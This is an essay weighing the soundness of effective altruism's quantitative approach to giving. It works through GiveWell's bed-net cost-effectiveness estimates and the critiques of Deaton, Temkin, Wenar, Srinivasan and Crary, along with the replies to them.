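# Is effective altruism's quantitative approach to morality sound?

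## What does effective altruism calculate, and why?

Effective altruism is the project, and the movement around it, of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. Its followers give part of their income to the charities they judge to do the most good per dollar, and some choose their careers on the same basis. Several research organisations supply the figures. Most of the dispute over aid concerns GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 after working at a hedge fund. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, grew out of GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The movement's reputation in late 2026 is mixed. In *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, Olessa-Daragon and Mekkaoui (2026) recall that Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used effective altruism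 to make his fraud look virtuous. They also report that *The Economist* in October called it the most important idea of the century.

### From a drowning child to a choice between charities

Effective altruism's moral starting point is an argument from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer argued that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. He drew from this case the general principle that people ought to prevent something very bad when they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. On his argument, death from hunger or disease is very bad, a donation can prevent it, and the distance between donor and child makes no moral difference. It follows that people in rich countries who spend money on luxuries are much like a passer-by who keeps walking.

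This argument concerns whether to give. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two Oxford philosophers, extended it to the question of where to give. In 2009 they founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. If charities differ greatly in what they achieve per dollar, then a donor who picks a weak one lets people die whom the same money could have saved. Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, cites two figures that show the size of the gap. Training one guide dog and its owner cost £32,400, while MacAskill estimated that $3,400 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, would save a life. Even if a pound were worth only one dollar, the money spent on one guide dog would save nine people.

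The added step requires measurement. The passer-by at the pond can see the child and can see that wading in will work, but a donor has to trust somebody's measurement of what happens far away, and that measurement has to be expressed in some unit.

### The unit, the margin and the odds

For health the usual unit is the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY: one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that counts as equal to it. Srinivasan sets out MacAskill's example. On the scale he uses, a year with untreated AIDS is worth 0.5, a year with AIDS on antiretroviral drugs 0.9, and a year of blindness 0.4. Giving the drugs to a 40-year-old patient improves five years that she would have lived anyway, a gain of 0.4 in each, and adds five further years at 0.9:

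0.4 × 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 QALYs

Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 raises fifty years from 0.4 to 1:

0.6 × 50 = 30 QALYs

By this measure the cure does more than four times as much good. The weights come from people's ratings of health states, which vary depending on who is asked. Dialysis patients rate their own lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis estimate 0.39. Srinivasan says this could be because dialysis is less bad than outsiders think, or because patients forget how much better life was without it. We can't tell from the numbers which explanation is right.

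MacAskill adds two corrections from economics. The first is to measure the good that one more doctor or one more dollar does (the marginal value) rather than the average. Doctors in Britain save many lives between them, but an additional doctor saves few because the others already do most of the life-saving work. MacAskill estimates that an additional doctor does about a hundred times as much good in a very poor country as in Britain. The second correction is to count only the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened anyway. A doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives over a career, but if she had stayed away, someone else would probably have taken the post and saved most of them. A financier who gave $50,000 a year to bed nets for 40 years would, at $3,400 a life, save around 580 people whom nobody else would have saved. MacAskill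 and his colleagues later conceded that such counterfactuals are harder to work out than they had thought, since a new banker may add to the number of bankers rather than replace one. They stopped recommending the parts of banking they believe do direct harm.

Since no one knows in advance what an action will achieve, the sums also need probabilities. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

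expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A project with a 10% chance of saving 100 people and a 90% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 lives. A cost-effectiveness estimate divides the expected good of a programme by its cost, though people often quote the inverse, such as dollars per life saved.

### GiveWell's estimate for bed nets

Insecticide-treated nets protect sleeping children from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. To estimate the cost of saving a life with nets, GiveWell first calculates the cost of covering one young child, since young children are the most likely to die of malaria. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) gives the calculation for Uganda. Each net cost $4.25 to buy and deliver, households used 63% of the nets, 1.8 people slept under each net in use, and 17% of the population was under five.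 Dividing $4.25 by 0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17 gives about $22 per child.

The fullest recent calculation is for Ituri, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell recommended a $9.6 million grant there in August 2025 and published its reasoning in July 2026 (GiveWell, 2026). The ranges in the table run from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Step | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
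| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | $18–$30 |
| Children reached with $9.6 million | 400,000 | |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | 15%–32% |
| Additional children under nets | 300,000 | |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0–1.9 |
| Yearly death rate from malaria, under five | 1.1% | 0.44%–1.8% |
| Reduction in those deaths | 50% | 40%–60% |
| Deaths averted, under five | 2,500 | |
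| Cost per under-five death averted, before adjustments | $3,800 | |
| Cost per life saved, final figure | $3,700 | |

The core is one multiplication: 300,000 children × 1.5 years × 1.1% × 50% comes to about 2,500 deaths.

The inputs differ in quality. The effect of the nets has the best evidence, because it has been tested in randomised trials, and a pooled analysis of them found 45% fewer malaria cases. GiveWell applies that result to deaths and adjusts it for several factors, including mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. The death rate is much less certain. For the country as a whole, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) averages three estimates of the share of children who die before the age of five (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%). It attributes 56% of those deaths to malaria, 35.5% directly and the rest by assuming 0.569 indirect deaths for every direct one. GiveWell's estimate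 of the share of children who would have had nets anyway has changed considerably. In 2023 it assumed that 5% to 10% of people would get nets without a campaign. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a follow-up to an internal search for errors, reports that this number had been too low and that correcting it cut estimated cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25%.

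For Ituri, GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and downsides outside the main model, and subtracts 25% for factors specific to the grantee and 4% for the chance that its money merely displaces another funder's. The final $3,700 is the cost per life saved at any age. Counting older people's lives lowers the cost, but the deductions raise it by roughly the same amount.

Nets do more than save lives, and some other programmes save none. To compare benefits as different as preventing a child's death and doubling a household's income, GiveWell puts them on a common scale. Doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit. In the 2023 model, averting the death of a child under five counts as 116 units and averting an older person's death counts as 73. The 2,500 children in Ituri therefore come to 290,000 units, or about 0.03 per dollar. That is about 9 times GiveWell's benchmark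 of roughly 0.003 units per dollar, the value of simply raising poor people's consumption. Including older people's lives, higher incomes in later life and the adjustments raises the multiple to 16. As of May 2026, GiveWell funds programmes with a multiple of at least 6.

GiveWell has approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for malaria nets across the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) between 2027 and 2029. Coefficient Giving (2026) is paying $212 million of this. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how GiveWell's researchers tested their model against outcomes before committing the money. Provinces hold their net campaigns at different times, so the researchers compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had just received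 nets. Malaria infections and child deaths were lower where campaigns had taken place. Few charities have a comparable check, but GiveWell ran this study on its own programme. It has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

### Why the evaluators distrust their own sums

Varying only the malaria death rate across its range moves the Ituri result between 6 and 25 times the benchmark. For the $276 million grant, the middle half of the plausible results runs from 5.4 to 20.8, so the lower end falls just short of GiveWell's bar. In its current policy on cost-effectiveness, updated in September 2026, GiveWell warns that the estimates "should not be taken literally". In 2011, its staff had already examined a widely used published estimate for deworming and found errors that put it off by a factor of about 100 (GiveWell, 2017).

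In the same year Karnofsky gave a general reason for distrust, in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). His homely example is a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars beside one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, and they are right, because three reviews say little and most restaurants are not perfect. An estimate of a charity's value deserves the same treatment. The donor begins with a prior, an expectation about how much good donations of this kind usually do, and then combines it with the new estimate by Bayes's rule. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the result is an average of the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

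adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose donations usually do 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1, and a charity has an estimate of 100. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is (1 + 1) ÷ 1.01, or about 2. If the error is 100, the adjusted value is about 1.01, barely above the prior mean. A charity with an estimate of 5 and an error of 0.5 has an adjusted value of 4.2, which is higher than both. Rules of thumb don't fix the problem, because a donor who cut the first estimate by 90% would still expect 10 units of good, five times the adjusted value.

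Ord replied in the comments that he agreed about the adjustment, but that Karnofsky had conflated choosing the option with the highest expected value with calculating that value correctly. Only careless calculation was at fault. He also doubted that the bell curve fits every case. Some health programmes save almost as much money as they cost, or more, so very high values do occur, and a prior that allows for them shrinks a high estimate less. Dario Amodei, who supplied the mathematics for the post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, said that expected value is fine as a goal but that explicit formulas are very often a poor way to pursue it. Karnofsky admitted that he could not write down his own prior and relied partly on intuition, with the risk of believing what he wished to believe. This is a real weakness, because although his formula shows that weak evidence calls for a discount,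 he had to judge its size himself.

GiveWell now applies the discount to the inputs, as *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains. A long-run trial found that deworming in childhood raised adult income by 10%, and GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect. Noah Haber, who won a prize in a contest GiveWell held for criticism of its work, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell declined, arguing that its inputs are already discounted and that a second discount would overcorrect. It still ranks programmes by its best guess and gives weight to track records and expert opinion. It concedes that it cannot know whether its corrections make its estimates more accurate, since nobody observes the true values.

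When the US Department of War declared that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism", Singer restated the pond argument in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (October 2026). He also pointed to the $1.4 billion that donors have directed to charities through GiveWell, which is expected to save 340,000 lives. That figure for lives saved is a sum of estimates like the one for Ituri and shares their uncertainty. But even if the true number were a third of that, the donations would still save more than 100,000 people, and Singer's case against those who dismiss the movement as frivolous would stand.

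### Dividing the money among worldviews

Better data on malaria will narrow the range of estimates for bed nets, but it won't settle how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a person's. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, found that thoughtful people disagree widely on that question. According to the 2018 update that Raemon (2018) shared on the forum LessWrong, Open Philanthropy used the word "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that may be impossible to evaluate and that determine which grants look best. It responded by dividing its money among several worldviews and looking for the best grants within each.

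Karnofsky's reason for dividing the money was strong uncertainty about which worldview is the most reasonable. A funder that simply followed the highest number could end up staking its whole budget on one contested answer. Investors spread their money for a different reason, which is that a large loss could ruin them. A foundation that fails to do any good does not go bankrupt, and Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy aimed to be neutral about risk. No formula fixes how to divide the money, however, so the funder has to rely on judgment where the most money is at stake. Within global health, Coefficient Giving still relies on GiveWell's calculations. It expected its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations to bring GiveWell's threshold for grants roughly level with its own.

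### Three claims that the dispute runs together

People who attack or defend effective altruism's use of numbers may mean any of three claims. The most modest is that numbers should inform giving. It assumes only that estimates can reveal large differences, such as the one between the good done by a guide dog and by several thousand bed nets, even when the exact figures are wrong.

A stronger claim is that all goods can be ranked on one scale. A donor choosing between two malaria programmes doesn't need such a scale, because they can compare deaths averted, but one choosing between averting deaths and raising incomes needs some way to trade one against the other. GiveWell's working answer assigns 116 units to a young child's life, a figure its staff say rests on value judgments, not measurement. Srinivasan is criticising the claim that all goods can be ranked on one scale when she calls QALYs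 "a universal currency for misery".

The third claim is that one should always maximise expected value. Someone could accept the first two and still prefer saving ten people for certain to a 1% chance of saving 1,001, although the gamble has the higher expected value, 10.01 lives. Karnofsky's 2011 argument does not refute this claim, because a properly adjusted estimate is still an expected value. The case for bed nets does not depend on the claim, because putting 300,000 additional children under nets is likely to avert deaths, unlike a gamble with a small chance of a large benefit.

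## Do the estimates capture what aid really does?

GiveWell estimates how a programme affects the people it reaches, then makes percentage adjustments for some wider effects. Angus Deaton, who won the 2015 Nobel prize in economics, argues that aid's most important effect is on governments. If he is right, a charity could save as many lives as GiveWell expects and still leave a country worse off.

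### How aid could weaken a government

Deaton made the argument in *The Great Escape* (2013), and the philosopher Larry Temkin sets out the steps in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2019). A government that depends on taxes has to keep its taxpayers reasonably content. They want a say in how it spends their money, and if it ignores them they may stop paying or replace it. Outside money reduces this pressure, because the government can carry out its plans with lower taxes and citizens have a weaker claim over money that was never theirs. Officials then have more reason to please donors than voters, and they can blame the aid groups when a clinic runs out of medicine.

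Deaton accepts that aid has built roads and clinics that would not otherwise exist. But he thinks bad institutions are the main cause of poverty, so large flows of aid that weaken institutions do the opposite of what donors intend. In his view, this explains why many countries that received a lot of aid have made little lasting progress.

Temkin adds that aid can do harm even without corruption or bad government. Aid groups pay better than ministries do, so they attract doctors, engineers and accountants whom the public sector badly needs. Some of these people take jobs as drivers or clerks because even those pay more. Nobody counts what the ministry loses, though the aid group can count what its new employee achieves. Temkin argues that donors overlook the net effect, but he doesn't claim that it is always negative.

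### The Boston Review forum

Deaton applied his argument to effective altruism in 2015, in a response to an essay by Peter Singer in *Boston Review*. He objected that the "price lists" for children's lives come mostly from randomised trials, which measure a programme's immediate effects and miss its unintended consequences. He also doubted that results carry over from one place to another. The benefit of deworming, for example, probably depends on climate and on how people dispose of human waste. He wrote that the World Bank and government aid agencies have not ended poverty, even though they use the same evidence as GiveWell and have far more money.

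Deaton's point about unintended consequences identifies a real limit of trials. A trial compares villages that receive nets with villages that don't. If aid made the national government less responsive, both groups would suffer equally and the comparison would not detect the harm. So a good trial result for nets is not evidence for or against this mechanism.

Whether trial results hold in other places is easier to investigate. *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that recorded malaria rates rose in Benin, Ghana, Mali, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) as more people got nets. Those records are poor, and GiveWell bases its recommendation on the trials instead. Its later comparison of households on either side of provincial borders in the DRC is a better answer, because it measured what happened in the country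 receiving the money.

Daron Acemoglu, another economist in the forum, worried about charities taking over the work of the state. When outsiders provide health care, citizens have less reason to trust or monitor their government, and the state may never develop the ability to provide it. He also thought it impossible to measure how a charity affects economic development, which has done more than anything else to reduce poverty. He added that his objections would have little force if effective altruists remained a small group.

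Deaton's most provocative example was Rwanda. He accused President Paul Kagame of "farming" children, meaning that he let more of them live in exchange for foreign support for his oppressive government. Agnes Binagwaho, then Rwanda's health minister, called this racist in *Angus Deaton's Cartoonish Moral Calculus* (Dr. Agnes, 2015). She pointed to health insurance for all Rwandans and a historic fall in maternal deaths, and asked whether Deaton thought the country would be more democratic if it neglected basic needs. She did not answer the charge of repression, and as a minister she was not a neutral witness. But the example fits Deaton's theory badly, because the theory predicts that aid lets a government neglect its people, whereas by his own account Kagame won aid by providing them with health care.

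Singer replied that Deaton himself had called the case for aid against diseases such as HIV and smallpox strong. He answered the complaint that nobody asks the poor what they want by saying that cash grants leave the choice to them. He also wrote that effective altruists will support political reform if it offers a higher expected value than bed nets. Ben Kuhn calls this last move "the slippery utilitarian" in his post of that name. Eva Vivalt's *In defense of effective altruism* argues, much as Singer does, that many criticisms of the movement's choices are valid but that its principles don't require those particular charities. Singer's reply protects the principle, but it leaves open whether the people now applying that principle would notice a political harm that their methods can't measure.

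### When each gift helps and all of them harm

An obvious answer to Deaton is to support only charities that do more good than harm. Temkin thinks this may not be enough, because of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called an each-we dilemma, in which each person does what is best but together they produce a worse result. For example, each fisherman gains by catching more fish, but all of them lose when the stock collapses.

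Temkin's moral version starts from the principle that a larger total burden can be better than a smaller one if a great many people each bear a tiny part of it. He draws this from a case in which an aid group can spare either 1,000 people fifty years of hunger or 4,000,000 people one week of it. The first option prevents 2.6 million weeks of hunger and the second prevents 4 million. Many people still prefer the first, because fifty years of hunger ruins a life and a week does not.

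He then imagines Uhuru, who sees a child drowning in a reservoir that supplies a million people. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer brain damage, but if she dives in with it on, the battery will leak a trace of poison into the water. On Temkin's principle she should dive at once, even if the tiny harms to everyone else add up to more than the harm to the child. But if 30,000 other people face the same choice and reason as she does, the poison may do more harm than all their rescues do good. Temkin suggests that donors may be like Uhuru. One donation might save a life while weakening a government by an amount too small to measure, but a million donations might weaken it a great deal.

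Temkin hesitates to follow Deaton's advice. The countries in question already have unresponsive governments, so withholding aid would mean letting people suffer now in the hope that their rulers improve later. He notes that effective altruism could endorse withholding aid if the expected long-term gain were large enough. Deaton's worry is therefore that current estimates omit a large effect of aid, not that it is wrong to count effects at all.

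### MacAskill's reply

William MacAskill (2019), in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*, first objects that Temkin offers no evidence that charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation do net harm. Temkin admits this, but says gathering data is a job for social scientists. MacAskill replies that the data exist and that Temkin relies almost entirely on one chapter of one book. He also argues that almost any action might do harm, including buying goods from a poor country, so the question is how likely and how large the harm is.

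MacAskill also argues that the sceptics have a different target, since they mostly criticise aid that governments give to other governments to raise economic growth. The evidence on growth is hard to interpret because there are only about 80 countries to compare and donors may give more to the countries doing worst. He thinks a reasonable person could conclude either that aid helps growth modestly or that nobody can tell. The record in health is much clearer. The eradication of smallpox has saved over 60 million lives since 1980, and international aid paid a third of the cost. In the same book that Temkin uses, Deaton credits health campaigns with saving millions of lives.

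MacAskill claims that the known benefits of bed nets are large and that nobody has shown a harm of similar size, not that nets have no side effects. Nets probably add to mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, and giving them away may put local sellers out of business.

He argues that the dilemma depends on assuming both that each gift does more total harm than good and that many small harms can never outweigh a few large ones. He rejects both assumptions. If each gift does more good than harm, he says, then a million gifts do too. He allows one exception, in which benefits add up but harms multiply, and sees no reason to think aid works that way.

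This last step depends on how a donor measures the effect of one gift. Let V(N) be the net good that N gifts do together, with V(0) = 0. Then

V(N) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(N) − V(N − 1)]

If each gift does more good than harm, given the gifts before it, the gifts together must do more good than harm. Suppose that each gift saves one life, and that N gifts together cause N²/1,000 deaths by weakening the government. The first gift does almost no harm, but 1,200 gifts save 1,200 lives and cause 1,440 deaths, a net loss of 240 lives. The 1,200th gift saves one life and causes about 2.4 deaths, so this case only resembles Temkin's dilemma. A donor who asks what difference her gift makes, given what everyone else is giving, will see that she should keep her money. Harms that grow faster than the number of gifts therefore mislead only donors who ignore what others give.

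A harm that comes all at once is more troublesome. Suppose a government stops answering to its taxpayers once it has received 500 gifts, 1,500 people die as a result, and further gifts make it no worse. If donors make 1,000 gifts and each gift saves one life, they save 1,000 people but cause 1,500 deaths. Yet if one donor withdraws, the other 999 gifts still keep the government above the threshold, and one more person dies. Each donor is therefore right to give, even though the gifts together do more harm than good. This case doesn't depend on Temkin's principle about spreading burdens. MacAskill's argument doesn't rule it out, although neither he nor Temkin gives evidence that such a threshold exists.

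Small donors can't solve this problem by calculating more carefully, but a large funder can consider how its whole budget affects a country. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving decided together on the large grant for nets in the DRC, so in that case the two organisations make up much of the "we" in the dilemma.

### When is Deaton right?

Temkin expanded his article into a 2022 book, *Being Good in a World of Need*. In a review, Marcos Picchio proposes replacing the book's question "What if Deaton is right?" with "When is Deaton right?". Deaton's mechanism resembles the "resource curse", the tendency of governments with oil or minerals to neglect their taxpayers. It is strongest when the money goes to the state. Effective altruists mainly support aid from charities and other private groups, which makes up only 25–30% of transfers from rich countries to poor ones. The economist Rachel Glennerster,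 in *The role of economics in ethics*, also took Deaton to be attacking governments' aid policies.

The distinction does not fully protect the charities. Deaton notes that a clinic run by a charity may free up government money for other purposes, and that governments find ways to tax or divert charities' funds. In a footnote, Temkin says most development economists would see only a difference of degree between the two kinds of aid, but Picchio finds that Temkin cites nothing to support this. Deaton also says a campaign against a single disease may draw staff and attention away from the ordinary clinics that treat everything else, though he still sees a role for outside money in some health projects.

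The mechanism is therefore most worrying where aid is large compared with tax revenue, passes through officials' hands, and pays for services that the state would otherwise have to provide. Bed nets meet the last condition, since a health ministry could buy them, but the size of the aid is less of a concern. The DRC grant comes to about $92 million a year in a country of more than 100 million people, or less than a dollar each. That is too little to stop a government from depending on its taxpayers, though it adds to all the other aid the country receives.

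### Wenar's charges against GiveWell

The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar attacked the estimates themselves in "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" (*WIRED*, March 2024). He complained that GiveWell advertises the lives its charities save and leaves out the people they harm. He wanted it to also display prominently the deaths they are expected to cause.

One of Wenar's examples concerns a programme that pays parents to have their infants vaccinated. Armed robbers attacked a site connected with it and killed two people. GiveWell reported the attack on a page that Wenar's article links to, but did not include the deaths in its cost per life saved. In *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter calculated that including such killings would raise the cost from $4,559 to $4,776. That result actually corresponds to one additional death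 for every $100,000 donated. Two deaths would raise the cost to about $5,000. Even this probably overstates the harm, since it treats one attack in a violent region as a regular effect of the programme. Leaving out the deaths therefore changes the estimate by about a tenth at most.

Wenar also raised the problem of people fishing with bed nets. The fine mesh catches young fish, and the insecticide can kill others. GiveWell's *Putting the problem of bed nets used for fishing in perspective* (2015) responds to a *New York Times* article on the subject. That article relied on a study of villages along Lake Tanganyika, where about 90% of households fished with nets, and it cited no study linking the nets to falling fish stocks. Researchers have since published more on the question, as Wenar pointed out, so GiveWell's post is no longer a sufficient answer.

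GiveWell's estimates already deduct nets that nobody sleeps under, but they do not include damage to fisheries. That damage would have to cause roughly 67,000 deaths to cancel the benefit of the DRC grant, and many nets go to places with no fishery. Fishery damage could still deprive a lakeside village of its income, and a national average would not show that loss.

GiveWell replied in the same discussion that its research does take side effects into account, that its own website already contained most or all of Wenar's information, and that parts of his article were misleading or inaccurate. Another commenter thought the article's comparison was lopsided because Wenar asks readers to picture the people whom aid might harm, but not the people who will die if donors stop giving. This is a fair criticism of the article as advice to donors, but GiveWell should still check whether the harms it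 leaves out are as small as it expects.

Wenar's criticism of thin evidence is stronger, although his best example doesn't involve GiveWell. MacAskill had written that giving $3,000 to the Clean Air Task Force, a lobbying group, would prevent 3,000 tonnes of carbon emissions. Wenar traced the figure to a report by a researcher who had recently finished a PhD. The researcher had asked the group, its funders and some unnamed sources how well its campaigns had worked, and had filled the gaps with guesses. Some defenders of effective altruism conceded this point. One commenter, who supported the later work of Founders Pledge, the organisation behind the report, agreed that MacAskill should not have used the figure as his main evidence and recalled advising him against it. Bed nets have been tested in randomised trials and lobbying has no comparable evidence, but readers see a precise number for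 both.

In an open letter to young effective altruists that followed the article, Wenar argued that donors should share the credit for saving a life with everyone else whose work was necessary, from the makers of the nets to the people who deliver them. Suppose that a donor and a health worker are both needed to save one child. Each can truthfully say that the child would have died without them, but together they have saved only one child. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, would give each of them half the credit.

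However, shared credit is a poor guide to action. Parfit imagined four people who can save 100 lives only if all four take part. One of them could save 50 other people alone. If she counts only her share of the 100, staying saves 25 lives and leaving saves 50, so she leaves and the 100 die. A donor deciding whether to give should ask what difference the gift makes. Wenar's point applies to boasting and to adding up the lives that several groups each claim to have saved.

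Wenar's final charge is that donors answer to nobody. A villager who dislikes a programme can't vote out GiveWell or the charity it funds. Wenar prefers the example of a surfer who gives money to people he knows in Indonesia. They can at least complain to him in person, but most of the world's poor don't know a donor. Cash grants give recipients some power but don't remove the problem. Local staff of GiveDirectly, the best-known cash charity, for example, stole money meant for poor people in the DRC.

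GiveWell has acknowledged part of this weakness. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* describes its search for gaps in its research on four charities that had received over $1 billion, and lists a failure to engage with outside experts as one of them. GiveWell reports that its staff then spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before. This makes mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't give aid recipients a vote.

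### What the aid cuts can show

In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid and then dismantled USAID, its main aid agency. Other rich countries also announced cuts. If health aid saves as many lives as its supporters say, deaths should rise when it stops.

The largest figures come from models. Cavalcanti and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet* in 2025, compared death rates with USAID spending across 133 countries and estimated that the agency's programmes had prevented about 91 million deaths in two decades. They projected that the cuts would cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. These forecasts depend on the assumption that spending caused the lower death rates and that cutting it will have the opposite effect. Comparisons between countries also face the same difficulties here as in the research on growth.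 Other researchers multiply the number of people who lost a service by earlier estimates of the lives it saves per recipient. This is useful for planning, but it can't confirm the earlier estimates because it relies on them.

Far fewer deaths have been counted than estimated. In March 2025 Nicholas Kristof of *The New York Times* reported the death of Peter Donde, a ten-year-old in South Sudan who had lived with HIV from birth. The health worker who made sure he got his medicine had lost her American funding. Cases like this show that the cuts killed people, but not how many. Calculating a total would require reliable death records, which the poorest countries seldom have, and a comparison with similar places that kept their funding.

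The cuts also test Deaton's theory, which implies that governments will do more for their citizens when outside money disappears. Nigeria's lawmakers did add $200 million to the 2025 health budget to make up for lost American aid, which suggests that aid had been replacing some public spending. It will take more than one year's budget to tell whether Nigerians gain more say over their government as a result.

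## Does counting neglect injustice and the claims of individuals?

Deaton and Wenar doubt that the estimates are accurate. Other critics would object even to accurate estimates, because they think counting benefits hides the injustice that makes people poor and ignores what we owe to particular people.

### Srinivasan's review of *Doing Good Better*

One of Srinivasan's arguments in her 2015 review of MacAskill's book is that he says little about why the poor are poor. She lists debt, war, corruption, international trade and the exploitation of labour among the causes he doesn't address, and notes that the word "oppression" appears only once. She also finds it ironic that he sells giving in the language of capitalism, as a deal like "buy one, get 99 free". Some effective altruists answered in *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, where one commenter wrote that a person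 can think at the margin without endorsing modern capitalism. A guide to choosing charities can also omit the causes of poverty and still recommend good ones, unless those causes affect what donors should do.

Srinivasan also argues that effective altruism's calculations are hard to apply to radical politics. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become members of Parliament, and he used that rate and the resources an average member controls to value her attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asks how anyone could make the same calculation for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, who hopes for a society unlike any that exists. The less certain the figures are, the more a donor has to rely on ordinary judgment, so the method adds least in the political cases that matter most. The method is still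 just as useful for choosing between malaria programmes. Srinivasan set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly when she was halfway through reading MacAskill's book.

Srinivasan also argues that ethics starts from one's own point of view, not from that of the universe. MacAskill visited a hospital in Addis Ababa that treats fistula, a childbirth injury, and hugged some of the patients. He later decided not to give to its main charity, because it was arbitrary that he had met these women and not others whom his money could help more. Srinivasan replies that it is equally arbitrary which friends and relatives we have, yet these ties give us reasons to act. You should console a bereaved friend because your friend is in distress, whether or not you have already done enough good elsewhere.

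Srinivasan concedes that nothing in principle stops effective altruists from counting justice or self-determination as goods, or from backing a revolution. She points out that Friedrich Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Capital*. The concession weakens her complaint about causes, since MacAskill could include justice in his calculations. It doesn't affect her point about friendship, because someone who stays with a friend isn't trying to increase the total amount of friendship.

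### What animal activists say they have lost

*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), a collection of essays edited by Carol Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen, deals mostly with animal advocacy, where a few evaluators have great influence over funding. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (Crary 2021), an earlier article with the same title as Crary's chapter, examines the 2019 recommendations of Animal Charity Evaluators, which does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for aid. Six of the eight farmed-animal groups the evaluator recommended mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. It explained that it was more confident in assessing short-term reforms than attempts to change the system. Crary sees this as a "measurability bias", a preference for whatever is easiest to measure.

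According to Crary, some groups have lost part of their funding because of low ratings, and others have changed their missions to get better ratings. She says the groups that evaluators undervalue include animal sanctuaries, campaigns against factory farms in poorer countries, and vegan organisations in Black neighbourhoods that work through churches and local markets. The activist Brenda Sanders argues in "How Effective Altruism Fails Community-Based Activism" that outsiders who don't know Black communities can't judge what works there. Drawing on her chapter and another on Brazil, *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* gives the example of plant-based meat, whose promotion does little for people who can't afford it and live far from any shop that sells it.

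Another chapter, "Animal Advocacy's Stockholm Syndrome" by Andrew deCoriolis and colleagues, describes how a successful campaign can backfire. Cage-free eggs are an improvement on eggs from caged hens, but in India many hens still range freely all their lives. If campaigners there recommend cage-free eggs, a well-meaning shopper may buy factory-farmed ones instead of traditional eggs, which are far better for the hens.

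Evaluators could try to correct such mistakes with better data, but Crary sees a more basic problem. She thinks people need a developed moral sensibility to see what matters in a social situation, and that someone who tries to judge without any particular point of view gives up that sensibility. A society can look free and equal to those who do well in it. An evaluator who takes their view as neutral will miss structural injustice, the harm that institutions do when they are working normally. Crary adds that acting rightly sometimes means giving people what they are owed, which can conflict with increasing their welfare. She concludes that it makes no sense to speak of doing "the most good".

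Crary's account of perception gives evaluators a good reason to listen to the people affected. But evaluators still have to make comparisons, because two groups that understand an injustice equally well may apply for the same grant. According to the same review, even people who suffer from social problems find their causes hard to make out. Crary allows that welfare reforms may reduce the pain of many animals and might even hasten the end of factory farming, though she thinks they might also prolong it. We can't use a theory of moral perception to determine which will happen, because that is a question about consequences.

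The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends effective altruism, objects that the book never compares the activists' losses with the gains to others. Suppose an evaluator moves $100,000 from a sanctuary to a campaign that gets thousands of hens out of cages. The sanctuary's loss is real, but it isn't enough to determine whether the move was a mistake. Chappell adds that groups losing grants would complain even if the funders had chosen perfectly. He makes an exception for the chapter on Indian eggs, which describes a harm to the animals themselves.

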